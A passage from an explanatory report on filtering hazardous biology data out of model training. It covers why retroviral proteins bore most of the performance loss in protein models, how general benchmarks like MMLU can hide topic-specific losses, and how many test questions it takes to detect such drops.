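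In the 3-billion-parameter model, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the lost language-modelling performance, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. The next family accounted for 6.6 percent. Retroviruses made up only about 3 percent of the viral sequences that the filter removed. Their share of the loss depends partly on the mix of test proteins, but it is still far larger than their 18 percent share of those proteins.

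The likely reason is that a filter can only remove what the model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins much better than those of any other family, so filtering could reduce performance on them the most. At the two largest model sizes, families whose proteins the unfiltered models predicted better tended to show a larger drop after filtering, although the correlation was moderate.

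Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models predicted how mutations would affect proteins. They scored each model by how closely its ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements, with 1 for a perfect match. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average score on viral tests by 0.124. The average fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus tests, but by only 0.018 on the nine tests of influenza's family. The retrovirus tests accounted for just over half of the total drop.

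The researchers removed all viral proteins, but the category's name poorly describes what the model lost. Someone who read only that name, or only the average score, would expect protection across all viruses. The same could happen with a text filter for "hazardous biology" if the unfiltered model already knew some hazardous topics well and others hardly at all.

In the 650-million-parameter model, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to viral predictions. The narrower filters mostly affected predictions for the viral families they removed, whereas in the Wikipedia experiment, removing biology also weakened medicine. Protein families may share less knowledge than school subjects do, which would let developers draw tighter boundaries around protein data than around prose.

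Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of the variation between sizes could be due to chance. They also stress that predicting proteins well is not the same as being able to cause harm. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored most of the lost performance.

### Would a benchmark notice the loss?

Developers often report that a filtered model does as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. Chen and colleagues, for example, found no significant drop in natural science. These results are good evidence that filtering does not ruin a model, but weaker evidence that a virologist or a gene therapist would find it just as useful.

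An average score can hide a large loss in one topic. MMLU has 57 topics, so if a model lost 20 points on one of them and the topics counted equally, its overall score would fall by about 0.35 points. That is smaller than the unexplained differences between scores for the same model in *Deep Ignorance*. General scores can even improve after filtering. Both filters in the Wikipedia experiment made the models better at history, geography and culture, because the researchers kept the amount of training fixed and other articles replaced the ones they removed. On a general-knowledge test alone, the strict filter would have looked like the best option, although it did the most damage to performance in medicine.

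O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to check that their models still knew harmless biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of this check because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio, and also left them out of their test of non-biological knowledge. Their reasoning is sensible, since a filter against dangerous virology will lower virology scores. But this means that neither check covered the subjects where the filter was most likely to remove something a legitimate user needed.

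Rathi and Radford counted MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions as part of the medicine they wanted to remove, so a lower score on them counted as a success. Neither team was trying to preserve the model's knowledge of virology. A developer with that aim could not rely on either set of results, because a fall in virology scores could mean that the model had lost dangerous details, ordinary textbook knowledge or both.

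The experiments that exposed the most collateral damage reported neighbouring subjects separately. Shilov and colleagues held back 5,000 articles from each category, and Maiwald and colleagues broke their results down by virus family. Both measured loss, which can detect small changes but does not show whether a doctor or scientist would notice them. Exam results are easier to interpret, but detecting a modest drop takes many questions. If a model answers about 60 percent of virology questions correctly, and a developer tests the filtered and unfiltered models on separate sets, each set needs about 750 questions for a five-point fall to exceed the usual margin of error. Giving both models the same questions would reduce that number. Specialists would still have to sort the questions into knowledge the model should keep and knowledge it should lose, and they may well disagree about some.
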